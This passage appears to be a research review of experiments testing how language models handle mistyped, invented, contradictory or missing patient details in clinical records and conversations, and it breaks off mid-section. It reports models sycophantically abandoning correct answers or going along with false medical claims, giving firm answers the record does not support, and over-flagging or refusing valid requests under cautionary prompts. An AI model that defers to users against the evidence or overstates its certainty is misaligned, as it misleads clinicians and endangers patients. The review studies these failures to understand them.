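*Clinical Agents Don't Care*, a preprint from October 2025, reports the experiment closest to the case of the nurse's mistyped age. The researchers tested agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Each agent received real emergency department records of ten visits by one patient and had to copy the diagnosis codes from the visit headers into the patient's chart. If it was uncertain, it could enter "UNKNOWN" instead of a code.

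The researchers ran one set of batches with ten sound records. In three other sets, they altered a single visit by replacing its whole header with another patient's, changing one digit of the medical record number, or shifting the patient's age. Six models made 1.2 million tool calls in total. The table shows how often three of the models flagged the altered visit.

| Model | Another patient's header | One digit of the record number | Shifted age |
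|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.4% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 4.4% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| GPT-5-chat | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5-chat also left its response blank in 12.6% of cases, but no one can tell from a blank response that the record is wrong. The other models rarely abstained.

The agents had instructions to copy codes, and nobody asked them to check whose records they were using. This is a reasonable defence when only the age was changed, because the diagnosis code still belonged to the right patient and copying it may have done no harm. It is a weaker defence when the headers were swapped, because the agent put another person's diagnosis in the chart when its instructions also allowed it to enter "UNKNOWN". GPT-4.1 sometimes did so, but it still copied the code in more than four out of five runs.

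Leaving out an instruction to check also makes the test more realistic, because the nurse who asked for a night-shift version of the plan didn't ask the assistant to confirm the patient's identity either.

Other features of the test make it harder to apply to her conversation. A patient's age rises over a series of visits, so a birthday could explain a small change but not a drop from 84 to 48. A model might also be more likely to notice a conflict when writing a care plan, which depends on the patient's age, than when copying a code, which doesn't. The results are a good reason to expect that models will sometimes accept a changed age without flagging it, but they don't show how often this happens in care-plan conversations.

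### Details that a model has but does not use

A model may register a new age and still give the same advice. The clearest test of this is *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026), which uses 467 questions about drug safety. Some test whether a model follows a guideline. Others are paired versions in which one controlled change to the patient's details alters whether a safety rule applies. All 28 models did worse on the changed versions, and mean accuracy fell from 63.6% to 45.1%.

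The apixaban dose for atrial fibrillation could provide such a pair, because the invented patient qualifies for the lower dose at 84 but not at 48. A model that recommended the lower dose at both ages would not have adjusted the dose for age.

The models did well when a patient detail directly gave a familiar reason not to use a drug, but poorly when a detail should have led them to narrow or withdraw a warning. Their written reasoning often mentioned the new information, but the final answer kept the old safety judgement.

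A nurse may therefore get a reply that mentions the corrected age but still gives advice for the old one. The pattern also suggests that a model would more readily add a warning when a patient turns out to be 84 than drop one when a patient turns out to be 48. Keeping an unneeded warning is not always the safer mistake, because it can lead to too low a dose of enoxaparin, which leaves the clot undertreated.

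Misapplying a detail, which these questions test for, is a different failure from silently accepting a wrong one. A model could score perfectly on the questions while accepting every mistyped age. A model that scored badly could keep the invented patient's falls precautions by accident, because it gave too little weight to her new age.

In *RxSafeBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models act on a risk already in the conversation. They generated 2,443 simulated consultations, each containing a contraindication or a drug interaction. The model had to choose one of three medicines: one that did not treat the patient's symptoms, one that treated them but was unsafe for that patient, and one that treated them safely.

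DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, with 59.27% correct on contraindications and 38.12% on interactions. GPT-4 scored 42.90% and 30.36%. The eight models averaged 28.18% on interactions, below the 33% expected from random guessing. This may be because the unsafe medicine does treat the symptoms, which makes it a plausible wrong answer.

The answer key for these scores may contain errors. The researchers treated a medicine as safe if their database did not list the risk they had built into that consultation, but it could have been unsuitable for another reason. GPT-4 and the other models are also old by now, and newer ones may do better. The test is still relevant to the apixaban case. If the drug stays on the patient's list, the model has the information it needs to flag the enoxaparin order but may not use it.

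A model can also introduce a wrong age itself. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), a paper on models that advise on inpatient care, one rater noted that the model had identified a 91-year-old patient as 45, an error nobody had planted. For another 91-year-old, the same rater objected that the model had not explicitly considered the patient's age. Nurses therefore need to check the age used in a plan even when they have entered every detail correctly.

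### Invented details

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested how models respond to a detail that can't be true. They created 300 simulated patient cases, each with one made-up laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition, and physicians checked the cases. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign".

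The team collected 5,400 answers from six models, run with their usual settings, with a cautionary prompt, or with the temperature (a setting that controls how much the output varies) at zero. An answer counted as a failure if the model elaborated on the made-up detail. Failure rates ranged from 50% to 82% across the six models, and lowering the temperature made no significant difference. Short cases had slightly higher odds of failure than longer versions with the same medical content.

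The cautionary prompt helped. Several of the same researchers later ran a similar test on GPT-5, which Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) describe in *New Model, Old Risks?*

| Models | Failures without the caution | Failures with the caution |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o by default and much better with the caution. It could evidently detect most of the inventions, but without the caution it usually accepted them. A hospital that judged the model by either figure alone would misjudge it. A nurse using a plain chat window is unlikely to type a caution first, so the higher rate is closer to what she would encounter unless someone has built the caution into the software.

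The failure rates do not measure how often the same caution would make a model wrongly question a real test or a correct diagnosis. An assistant that questioned everything would have no failures in this experiment, but it would give the nurse too many unnecessary corrections. The definition of failure is also broad, since a response can count as a failure for discussing a fictitious sign even if it recommends nothing dangerous.

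The caution may be less effective against a changed age. A cautioned model can check "serum neurostatin" against its general knowledge of blood tests and find no match. But a clot in a 48-year-old is not unusual, so the model would have to find the other age in the text to detect the change.

In a larger set of tests, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MHB*, placed 4,695 traps of 14 types in medical conversations and questions about case reports. One question asks for a patient's "CRHI", a tumour index that does not exist. A panel of 60 licensed physicians validated the material. The researchers scored each reply against a short list of criteria and calculated the share of criteria failed. The best model, Claude-4-Sonnet, failed 29.1% of them, and the worst failed 59.0%.

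One of the altered conversations is closer to a nurse's chat. A user reports severe chest pain and sweating, and the researchers changed the assistant's first reply so that it attributes the symptoms to stress and suggests rest. The user then asks how best to rest. To answer safely, the model has to reject advice that appears in the conversation as its own. The overall failure rates combine cases like this with fictitious tests, outdated guidelines and other traps, so they can't show how often a model would correct a care plan it had based on the wrong age.

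### Missing details

When an important detail is missing, the model has to detect the gap rather than reject a wrong detail, and then request the information or allow for the possible danger. Auger and Scott (2026) tested this in *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, using simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient with headache or facial pain. Each patient had one of 33 diagnoses. A complete transcript covered 40 clinical features, and the researchers produced shorter versions with 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% (eight) of them.

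Given complete histories, GPT-5.2 listed the correct diagnosis among its possibilities 97.5% of the time, and the smaller GPT-5-mini 84.9% of the time. The models also had to judge whether the patient needed a brain scan or a lumbar puncture (taking fluid from around the spinal cord), and could answer that it was inappropriate to decide on the information available. Finally, they chose how soon the patient should see someone. The researchers classed this choice as unsafe if the model told a patient with a life- or sight-threatening emergency to wait for a routine appointment or manage alone.

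| Result | GPT-5.2, complete history | GPT-5.2, 20% of history | GPT-5-mini, complete history | GPT-5-mini, 20% of history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to decide on a test | 5.2% | 13.8% | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| Unsafe choice in an emergency | 7.0% | 42.9% | 9.3% | 54.8% |

The first row is the stronger evidence of overconfidence. The models had an explicit option to decline, but GPT-5.2 used it for fewer than one decision in seven even when 80% of the history was missing. Its list of diagnoses did not get longer either, although the researchers had expected it to grow with uncertainty.

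The unsafe choices are harder to judge because none of the four options, which ranged from the emergency department to self-management, allowed the model to ask for more information. A transcript with eight features may contain nothing that suggests an emergency. Auger and Scott argue that a doctor would respond to missing information by asking questions or arranging urgent follow-up, but their results cover only the two models, so the experiment doesn't show how doctors would handle the same transcripts.

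Subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) typically calls for a lumbar puncture if the patient arrives between 12 hours and 14 days after it starts. When the transcript contained 40% of the history or less, both models advised against the procedure every time, even when they had listed the haemorrhage as a possible diagnosis. This result probably depends on very few patients, because the models advised against the procedure in 12.5% and 18.8% of cases across the group, which would fit two and three patients out of 16.

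Auger and Scott suggest that the models treat an absence of evidence as evidence that the disease is absent. The same inference would be dangerous with the invented patient's medication list, because a model could take the missing apixaban to mean that she doesn't take an anticoagulant. The model has more information here than in the simulation, since the nurse's first message still includes the drug. But the omission is harder to notice, because a medication list that lacks one drug doesn't look incomplete the way a transcript with most of its facts removed does.

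### Firm answers from incomplete records

A model with access to the patient's chart could look up missing details. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents tools for searching real hospital records and asked them questions about 750 cases, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. The agents could answer yes or no, or they could say that the record lacked the necessary data or that the evidence was medically ambiguous.

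All 16 systems gave firm answers to unanswerable questions more often than they declined questions they could have answered from the record. This was also true of the newer models, as this selection shows.

| Model | Firm answer when the record did not support one | No firm answer when the record did support one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.3% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.0% | 10.5% |
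| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 38.0% | 7.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 55.3% | 10.5% |

In one case, a patient with liver disease had become confused, and the question was whether the record established the trigger. An infection of the fluid in the patient's abdomen was possible, but no one had taken the fluid sample needed to rule it out, so the correct answer was that the data were lacking. Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a firm answer, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. Seven claimed that the infection had been ruled out.

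GPT-5.6 Sol was the only system to earn credit for pointing out that a likely cause had not been investigated, but it still answered no. Similarly, in some of the drug-safety questions, models mentioned a changed detail but kept the old answer. In both tests, the explanation was sensible but the conclusion didn't follow from it. A nurse who reads a careful note about a missing value should still check whether the plan below it depends on that value.

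In a shorter article on the benchmark, Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026) report that systems mostly repeated their own wrong answers over three attempts, so getting the same answer again is poor confirmation that it is correct.

The systems were also not very reliable when they answered that data were lacking. They were right between 46% and 67% of the time, depending on the system. If a ward assistant behaved like this, the chart would already answer many of its questions.

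The team determined the correct answers by having three models vote on each case, but two of them, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among the systems tested. This could have inflated those two systems' scores. Clinicians reviewed a sample and agreed with the majority verdict in 64 of 70 cases, but they relied on evidence the models had gathered and did not search the records themselves. Small differences between systems therefore deserve little weight. The tendency to answer too firmly is more convincing because it appeared in all 16 systems.

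The benchmark is the best evidence here on models from 2026, but it mainly concerns gaps in a record. Only two of its 25 scenarios focus on reconciling discrepancies. It also includes "lack of data" as an answer option for every question. When a nurse asks for a shorter care plan, the assistant is given no such option and would have to raise the problem unprompted.

### Models told to look for an error

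Researchers had earlier taken a more direct approach, telling the model that a text might be wrong. For *MEDEC*, a benchmark first released in late 2024, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2025) collected 3,848 clinical texts. Each was either correct or contained one planted error in the diagnosis, the next step in care, the drug, the treatment or the organism causing an infection. They instructed the model to check every sentence.

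Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate model at deciding whether a text contained an error, with 70.2% correct. Two doctors who reviewed a portion of the same texts scored 79.6% and 71.6%. Always answering "error" would have scored 51.3%, the share of texts that contained one, and ChatGPT scored below that. Even with a clear instruction and the kind of task doctors do, the models of that time made many mistakes, and so did the doctors.

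None of the five error types is a changed age, weight or allergy. The real hospital notes in the collection are still relevant, because each planted error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note. A model could find the error by comparing passages, as it could with the invented patient's two ages. But most of the test texts came from medical exam questions, where finding the error depends more on knowing the right treatment, and the combined score doesn't separate the two skills.

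Raters also agree less when the alteration is small. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI*, researchers replaced diagnoses with closely related ones, such as hypertension with prehypertension. They measured agreement between raters on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement between two people was 0.73 overall but only 0.30 on the altered diagnoses. Agreement between people and a model acting as a judge fell from 0.78 to 0.24.

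This also affects how far to trust the other experiments, because both *MHB* and *CliniCARE-Bench* use a model for some of their scoring. A model that misses a small substitution could give a wrong answer full credit. A ward error comparable to the prehypertension example would be entering an age of 78 for a patient who is 84.

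## Experiments on contradictions within a conversation

In a conversation, the model receives the second version of a detail after it has replied to the first, unlike in most of the tests with altered records. Researchers have mostly studied such conflicts with patients as the speakers. Several tests also use a false medical claim instead of a changed patient detail.

### Contradictions in real consultations

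In *Beyond Idealized Patients*, Li, Jie and colleagues (2026) compiled CPB-Bench, a set of 692 dialogues in which a patient says something that a doctor shouldn't simply accept. Most are real consultations from two Chinese health platforms, and the rest are role-played consultations in English. In 91 of the 692 dialogues, the patient makes incompatible statements about the same medical fact. For example, a parent tells the doctor that the baby has had a little millet porridge, then adds that they haven't introduced any new foods. In the others, patients make false medical claims, diagnose themselves or resist care.

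Eleven models read each dialogue up to the difficult statement and wrote the doctor's next reply. When the patient had contradicted herself, a reply failed if it used the information without resolving the inconsistency, so a model could pass by asking her which statement was right. GPT-4o flagged possible failures, and human reviewers confirmed or rejected them.

| Model | Failures on 91 contradictions | Share |
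|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 26% |
| Llama 70B | 14 | 15% |
| GPT-4 | 13 | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 | 9% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking version | 8 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 6 | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 4% |
| Qwen3-32B, standard version | 3 | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 2% |

Only 13% of the dialogues contained contradictions, but they accounted for 100 of the 189 failures. When models failed, they often adopted one of the patient's conflicting statements without mentioning the other (silent acceptance).

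The best models' low failure rates are partly due to the test conversations. Li and colleagues point out that the patients weren't trying to mislead anyone, so the counts don't measure worst-case performance. A model playing a doctor taking a history also has more reason to ask questions than one asked by a nurse for a finished night-shift plan. And reviewers confirmed only the failures that GPT-4o had flagged, so the counts may be too low. GPT-5's 2% is therefore weak evidence of how often it would overlook a change from 84 to 48.

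Li and colleagues then continued the conversation after each of the 189 failures, with a second model playing the patient. The doctor model corrected its mistake in only four cases, which shows that further conversation rarely leads a model to correct itself. The result doesn't show that models resist explicit correction, because the simulated patient kept to the facts of the original dialogue and wasn't instructed to point out the error. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), a paper on repairing failed conversations, describes earlier research that similarly found that models commit to a wrong interpretation early on and struggle to recover. Once a model has accepted 48 as the patient's age, it is unlikely to flag the age later when a nurse asks for a shorter section on mobility.

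### Deliberate contradictions and abnormal values

For a harder test, Li and colleagues edited 50 obvious contradictions into real dialogues about children, placing both conflicting statements in the last message. In one version, the speaker denied a health problem and then reported it. The other version reversed the order.

GPT-4 failed 40 times when the problem came second and 38 times when it came first. The corresponding figures were 24 and 27 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 9 and 15 for GPT-5. GPT-5 had failed only twice on the 91 natural contradictions, so a good score on ordinary consultations did not guarantee a good score here, even though both statements were in the same message. The invented patient's two ages are further apart in the conversation, with the model's own plan between them.

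A second stress test used 50 abnormal measurements. The researchers started from a real dialogue in which a patient gives a blood sugar of "eight hundred" and thinks it has been under control. They substituted other values, classing 23 as risky, 22 as life-threatening and five as impossible. A reply failed if it accepted or overlooked the value.

Llama 3.3 70B failed on 35 of the 50 values, GPT-4 on 31, GPT-4o-mini on 30, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on nine and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two. The published results for this test don't include GPT-5. When the models failed, they mostly reassured the patient or changed the subject. GPT-4 didn't flag any of the five impossible values, one of which was a creatinine of 30 mg/dL.

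The stronger models' results are encouraging for a slip such as typing 12 instead of 1.2 for the invented patient's creatinine, but less so for confusing 48 and 84 in her age, because neither age is abnormal.

### The cost of prompting for more caution

Li and colleagues also tried four changes to the prompt. One was an instruction to reason step by step. Another was a direct instruction that described all four difficult behaviours and the right response to each, such as asking a clarifying question before relying on contradictory information. In the other two, the model analysed the patient's statement before replying or reviewed its own draft.

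The researchers counted failures on the 692 difficult dialogues and unnecessary corrections on 352 normal ones. For most models, the direct instruction reduced failures the most, but it also made them challenge patients who had said nothing wrong.

| Model | Failures without → with the instruction | Unnecessary corrections without → with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 30 → 1 | 3 → 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 → 3 | 2 → 25 |
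| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 → 5 | 0 → 23 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 10 → 2 | 0 → 58 |
| GPT-5 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 6 |

The fall from 30 to 1 covers failures in all four behaviours, not only contradictions. GPT-4o did all the scoring, and its judgements of failures were 77.89% accurate when people checked them, so small differences in the table mean little.

For GPT-4, the instruction prevented a failure in about 4% of the difficult dialogues and added an unnecessary correction in about 12% of the normal ones. If one conversation in ten were difficult, the instruction would add about 26 unnecessary corrections for every failure it prevented. That might still be worthwhile if a nurse could dismiss each one in a few seconds and the failure was a doubled dose of enoxaparin. But she would have to keep reading the corrections even though most were unnecessary.

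GPT-5 seems to offer a better trade-off, although its figures come from very few cases. The instruction also had an unrealistic advantage, because it described the four behaviours in the test. A hospital that cared only about changed patient data could write a narrower instruction, which might cause fewer unnecessary corrections, but Li and colleagues didn't test one.

Step-by-step reasoning increased failures for eight of the 11 models. GPT-4's rose from 30 to 40 and GPT-4o-mini's from 16 to 40. Analysing the patient's statement first reduced failures for every model except GPT-5, whose failures rose from 3 to 11, but it increased unnecessary corrections for every model. Reviewing a draft reduced failures for five models and increased them for six. A nurse therefore can't rely on adding "think carefully" or "check your answer" to her message to catch a changed detail.

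### Tests with clinicians as users

Nurses write differently from patients, and a model may respond to them differently. *MedMT-Bench* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 simulated medical conversations, averaging 22 rounds each. In 53 of them, a health professional asks for treatment or nursing recommendations, and new information may conflict with the patient's history.

One group of 98 tests measures whether the model asks for clarification when the user's last message contains a wrong term or an unclear description. In the published example, the earlier history gives diarrhoea "7-8 times", but in the last message the user says three or four times a day without flagging the change.

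| Model | Clarification tests passed | Tests with professional users passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 51% | 55% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning setting | 50% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 25% |

These scores probably overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept questions that several models had already answered wrongly. The researchers also don't report a separate result for conflicting values. Still, the example is closer to the nurse's problem than most of CPB-Bench is, and the best of the seven leading models compared passed only about half the clarification tests.

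*MedMT-Bench* also tests whether a model confuses one person with another. A user may discuss more than one patient and then ask "How should he be treated?" GPT-5 passed 63% of the memory tests that include such questions. If a nurse asks about two patients in the same chat, the model could mix them up even if the nurse mistypes nothing.

Du, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, tested models with a physician as the user throughout. Their benchmark, PhysAssistBench, has 324 four-turn sessions built from real hospital records. The model can search the record, question a simulated patient and enter orders or updates. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent of 14 models, but it met at least 60% of the scoring criteria in every turn in only 23.5% of the English sessions. With a 75% threshold, it succeeded in 8%.

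The physicians in these sessions often leave things unsaid, as a nurse does when she asks for "a night-shift version". Eight of the models also answered explicit versions of the same requests. When a physician used a phrase such as "given all this" to refer to the whole discussion so far, the average score was 5.3 points lower than with the explicit wording. The loss is modest, but it shows that models can lose track of the patient's overall condition even when every detail is correct.

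Du and colleagues did not insert contradictions or change details between turns, so their scores measure general reliability in a clinician's session. A model could score well and still accept every unflagged change.

### Keeping a right answer and accepting a better one

A useful assistant should keep a sound answer when someone suggests a bad one, and change a poor answer when someone suggests a better one. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities in 17 models, using multiple-choice questions from two medical exam collections and a set of real clinical cases.

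A model first chose between the correct answer and one wrong answer. If it chose correctly, the next message offered another wrong answer and asked it to keep its answer or switch. This continued until the model switched or the wrong answers ran out. The researchers compared the result with the model's accuracy when given all the options at once.

Average accuracy fell by 13.5 to 17.3 percentage points, depending on the question set. GPT-5.2 lost at most 2.5 points, while GPT-4o lost 16.8 on the clinical cases. Qwen 3 32B kept the right answer to the end only 6% to 13% of the time, which is about the chance of three or four coin tosses all landing heads, so its responses probably didn't depend on the merits of the suggestions at all.

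Models had more trouble when every suggestion was wrong and the right answer was "none of the above". GPT-5.2 rejected the wrong suggestions through to the end on 49% to 70% of the questions, and GPT-4o on 19% to 41%. Guo and colleagues also calculate how far these rates fell from a starting level, but the size of the fall is doubtful because the starting figures in their table are identical to those for ordinary accuracy.

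In the last test, a model that had correctly chosen "none of the above" was then given either the right answer or another wrong one. GPT-5.2 switched to the right answer 89% to 93% of the time and to a wrong one 4% to 21% of the time. Qwen 3 32B switched about half the time in both cases, which Guo and colleagues call blind switching.

GPT-5.2's results suggest that a strong model can tell good suggestions from bad ones when medical knowledge is enough to judge them, but that knowledge can't establish a patient's age or weight. The test also made each conflict explicit by asking the model to stick or switch, whereas the nurse in the invented conversation doesn't point out the conflict.

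### Agreement with false medical claims

Some of this switching may be sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) separated sycophancy from ignorance by using facts that the models had already learned. For 50 drugs, they wrote requests that treated the brand name and the generic name as different drugs. One such request might be to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is the same medicine.

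GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, even though they had matched the names almost perfectly in earlier tests. When given permission to refuse and a reminder to recall the facts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason.

The team also trained two smaller models on 300 examples of refusing such requests. On a set of cancer drugs not in the training examples, GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100 out of 100. The trained models still complied with most reasonable requests (15 of 20 for GPT-4o-mini and 12 of 20 for Llama 3 8B), which Chen and colleagues consider a successful balance. The samples are small, but a ward assistant that refused a quarter of valid requests would be hard to use.

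In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials with five models and 500 medical questions, varying whether the user claimed to be a physician, a nurse, a medical student or a layperson. In some trials the user included a false claim with the question, and in others the user contradicted the model after it had answered correctly.

Models abandoned a correct answer after 6.99% of the later challenges but accepted only 2.53% of the claims that came with the question, so the two rates measure slightly different events. SycEval, an earlier study that used questions from the same collection, found more sycophancy when the claim came before the model's answer, so the effect of order may depend on the setting.

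| User's stated role | Gave in to a later challenge | Odds compared with a layperson |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 5.05% | 1 |
| Nurse | 5.77% | 1.23 |
| Medical student | 8.15% | 2.19 |
| Physician | 9.01% | 2.62 |

The odds, adjusted for differences between questions and models, show a clear effect for physicians and a small one for nurses. The choice of model made a larger difference. When a nurse challenged a correct answer, GPT-OSS-120B abandoned it 0.40% of the time, while a DeepSeek model did so 13.21% of the time.

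Models gave in to later challenges most often when the user offered no evidence. They gave in to 8.69% of these bare claims, compared with 5.67% of claims that cited several fake sources. A nurse who types a new age for a patient also gives no evidence, but she isn't disputing anything the model said. Models given the verified answer in advance still gave in to 6.30% of later challenges, down from 7.80% without it.

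### Why models accept changes without comment

The simplest explanation is that a model treats the new value as a correction. Li and colleagues' deliberate contradictions partly test this, because each order puts a different statement last. The table shows the total number of failed replies from all ten models in that test.

| What the failed reply did | Health problem reported second | Health problem reported first |
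|---|---|---|
| Relied on the health problem | 175 | 80 |
| Relied on the denial | 21 | 63 |
| Ignored the contradiction | 42 | 88 |
| Tried to fit both statements | 9 | 19 |
| Total | 247 | 250 |

Both the order and the content of the statements affected which one prevailed, and the models tended towards the more worrying one. The reported problem prevailed in 175 of 247 failures when it came second, while the denial prevailed in only 63 of 250 when it came second. The drug-safety questions with altered patient details showed a similar pattern, since the models had difficulty withdrawing a warning that no longer applied.

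This may help the invented patient a little, because her new age makes her look healthier. But the models ignored the contradiction twice as often when the reassuring statement came last. The test also can't show whether a model interpreted the second statement as a correction. To find out, researchers would need to compare the same change with and without a phrase such as "sorry, I mistyped".

Deference to the user has stronger experimental support. Ping and colleagues changed only the speaker's stated role and found that models gave in more often when the speaker was identified as a physician. Chen and colleagues showed that models go along with mistaken requests even when they contain the knowledge needed to recognize the mistake. Both studies concern false claims about medicine, and neither measured silent acceptance. A nurse, however, has better information about a patient's weight than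 the model does, so some deference there is reasonable.

Some researchers look for the cause in how developers train models. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers shape what the model produces. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* argues that a model can appear helpful by assuming the user is right. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* describes research by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five assistants across four tasks and concluded that it probably results from training. Guo and colleagues suspect that training also explains their own results, but they did not test this.

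Training on Chen and colleagues' 300 examples changed the models' behaviour directly, which is firmer evidence that training matters. It doesn't show what caused the original behaviour, and the models learned to refuse rather than to ask a question. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) cites several studies in which models answered too early on incomplete information. This fits the idea that training rewards answering over asking, but a model could also answer early because it failed to detect that anything was missing. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could train copies of one model that differ only in whether they are rewarded for asking useful questions, then change a patient's age partway through a conversation.

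The effect of direct instructions suggests that many models can notice a conflict but don't act on it by default. GPT-4's failures fell from 30 to one, which would be very unlikely if it couldn't recognize the problems. However, some of that improvement may have come from questioning patients more often in general, since its unnecessary corrections also rose.

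## Experiments on errors carried forward in long records

The models that Li and colleagues tested rarely corrected a mistake later in the conversation. *MedLoCoMo* (2026), a benchmark of long medical histories, cites Laban and colleagues' *LLMs get lost in multi-turn conversation*, first released in 2025, as evidence that assumptions and errors can compound from one turn to the next. Newer models may be steadier, as GPT-5.2 was in Guo and colleagues' test, but that test measured whether models resist a user's suggestions, not whether they recover from their own mistakes.

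A model working from a long conversation can keep an outdated fact or replace a correct one too readily. In the invented patient's conversation, it could do both. It could rewrite the plan around the wrong age when the nurse types 48 instead of 84, then still use the outdated clearance of 45 mL/min after she corrects the age the next morning. Telling the model to trust the latest message would help with the old clearance but not with the mistyped age. Most of the experiments on long records test whether models find and use old information, so they provide more evidence about outdated facts than about hasty replacements.

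### Predictions made with an earlier judgement in view

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, measured how a model's earlier output affects its next answer. They used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymized hospital records. Half later needed invasive ventilation (a machine that breathes for the patient through a tube). The researchers matched each of them with a patient who did not need it but was of the same sex and similar age, and in the same type of unit.

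The records provided 6,580 snapshots of the patients' condition, taken 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours after they entered intensive care and before any ventilation began. For each snapshot, the model estimated the probability that the patient would need ventilation within the next 24 hours.

The model made each estimate under two conditions. In one, it received only the patient's current data. In the other, it also received its own assessment from the previous snapshot, including the probability and reasons, and an instruction to keep or revise that assessment. Each patient's first snapshot had no earlier assessment, so the comparison covered the 4,580 later snapshots. The main model was Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download and run.

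Zeng and Zhang then repeated the experiment with a second matched group of 2,000 patients, in which the model predicted who would need a continuous infusion of drugs to raise blood pressure.

| Effect of seeing the earlier assessment | Ventilation | Blood-pressure drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Error increased | 46.2% of snapshots | 46.7% |
| Error decreased | 30.3% | 28.8% |
| No difference | 23.5% | 24.5% |
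| Average change in error | +3.62 percentage points | +3.44 points |
| Average change in estimated risk | +9.50 points | +10.03 points |

The ventilation test also covered seven other models, and the average error increased in all eight, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. The imbalance between harmful and helpful changes shrank with model size in the Qwen and Mistral families but grew slightly in MedGemma, a family trained for medicine.

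Part of the harm may come from a general upward drift in the estimates. At least half of the snapshots belonged to patients who did not go on to need ventilation, and for them any rise in estimated risk increases the error. Such a drift would be a fault but would not show that the model was still relying on an outdated judgement.

A further experiment separates the two explanations. Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's current data fixed and changed only the probability in the earlier assessment, setting it to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Raising it from 10% to 90% moved the new estimate by an average of 26.2 percentage points, and by 24.5 points for blood-pressure drugs. The average error was 58.8 points when the earlier probability favored the wrong outcome and 32.6 points when it favored the right one.

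It can be sensible to give an earlier judgement some weight, because a doctor who examined the patient six hours ago may know something that the latest figures don't show. In this experiment, however, the earlier assessment was only a number, with no reasons given. The current data already summarized the previous 24 hours, which covered the patient's whole time in intensive care, so the number added no information about the patient.

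The clearance of 45 mL/min in the invented patient's night-shift plan could have a similar influence after the nurse has corrected the age. But creatinine clearance, unlike the risk of ventilation, has a formula, so a model that recalculates it will get the right answer. Zeng and Zhang also altered an earlier judgement rather than a patient fact. Their result makes it plausible that a model would reuse the old clearance, but doesn't show how often it would.

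### How new measurements moved the estimates

In the reverse experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the earlier assessment fixed and invented new respiratory measurements. The strongest change raised or lowered the patient's breathing rate by 14 breaths a minute, oxygen saturation by seven percentage points and oxygen supply by four litres a minute. The table shows the average effect on the estimated risk of ventilation, in percentage points.

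| Size of the change | Patient worse | Patient better |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.43 | −11.66 |
| Moderate | +30.86 | −18.72 |
| Strong | +45.21 | −25.55 |

The model used the new evidence, moving its estimate in the right direction in at least 97% of the worsening cases and about 87% of the improving ones. When the new data repeated the old values, the estimate stayed the same 97% of the time. An earlier judgement can therefore distort a model's answer even when the model responds sensibly to new data.

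The estimates rose more after bad news than they fell after good news, partly because a risk of 20% has more room to rise than to fall. After Zeng and Zhang adjusted for this, the difference reversed slightly for subtle changes but remained for moderate and strong ones. The same tendency appeared in the drug-safety questions. An assistant with this tendency might keep a precaution in the care plan too long as a patient recovers.

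These results are also relevant to the opposite fault, replacing a correct fact too readily. The researchers made up the measurements, and the model moved its estimate by as much as 45 points in response. Accepting them was reasonable, since intensive-care patients do deteriorate within hours. But if a nurse typed an oxygen saturation of 88% instead of 95%, the model would presumably raise its risk estimate for a patient who was no worse. A ward needs the model to respond when a patient deteriorates, but that responsiveness also makes a plausible typing error more harmful.

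### Two failed prompts and a strict rule

Zeng and Zhang tested two prompts meant to keep the model from relying on its earlier answer. In one, they told the model to assess the current data before looking at the earlier assessment. In the other, they warned it that the earlier assessment could be inaccurate, outdated or overconfident.

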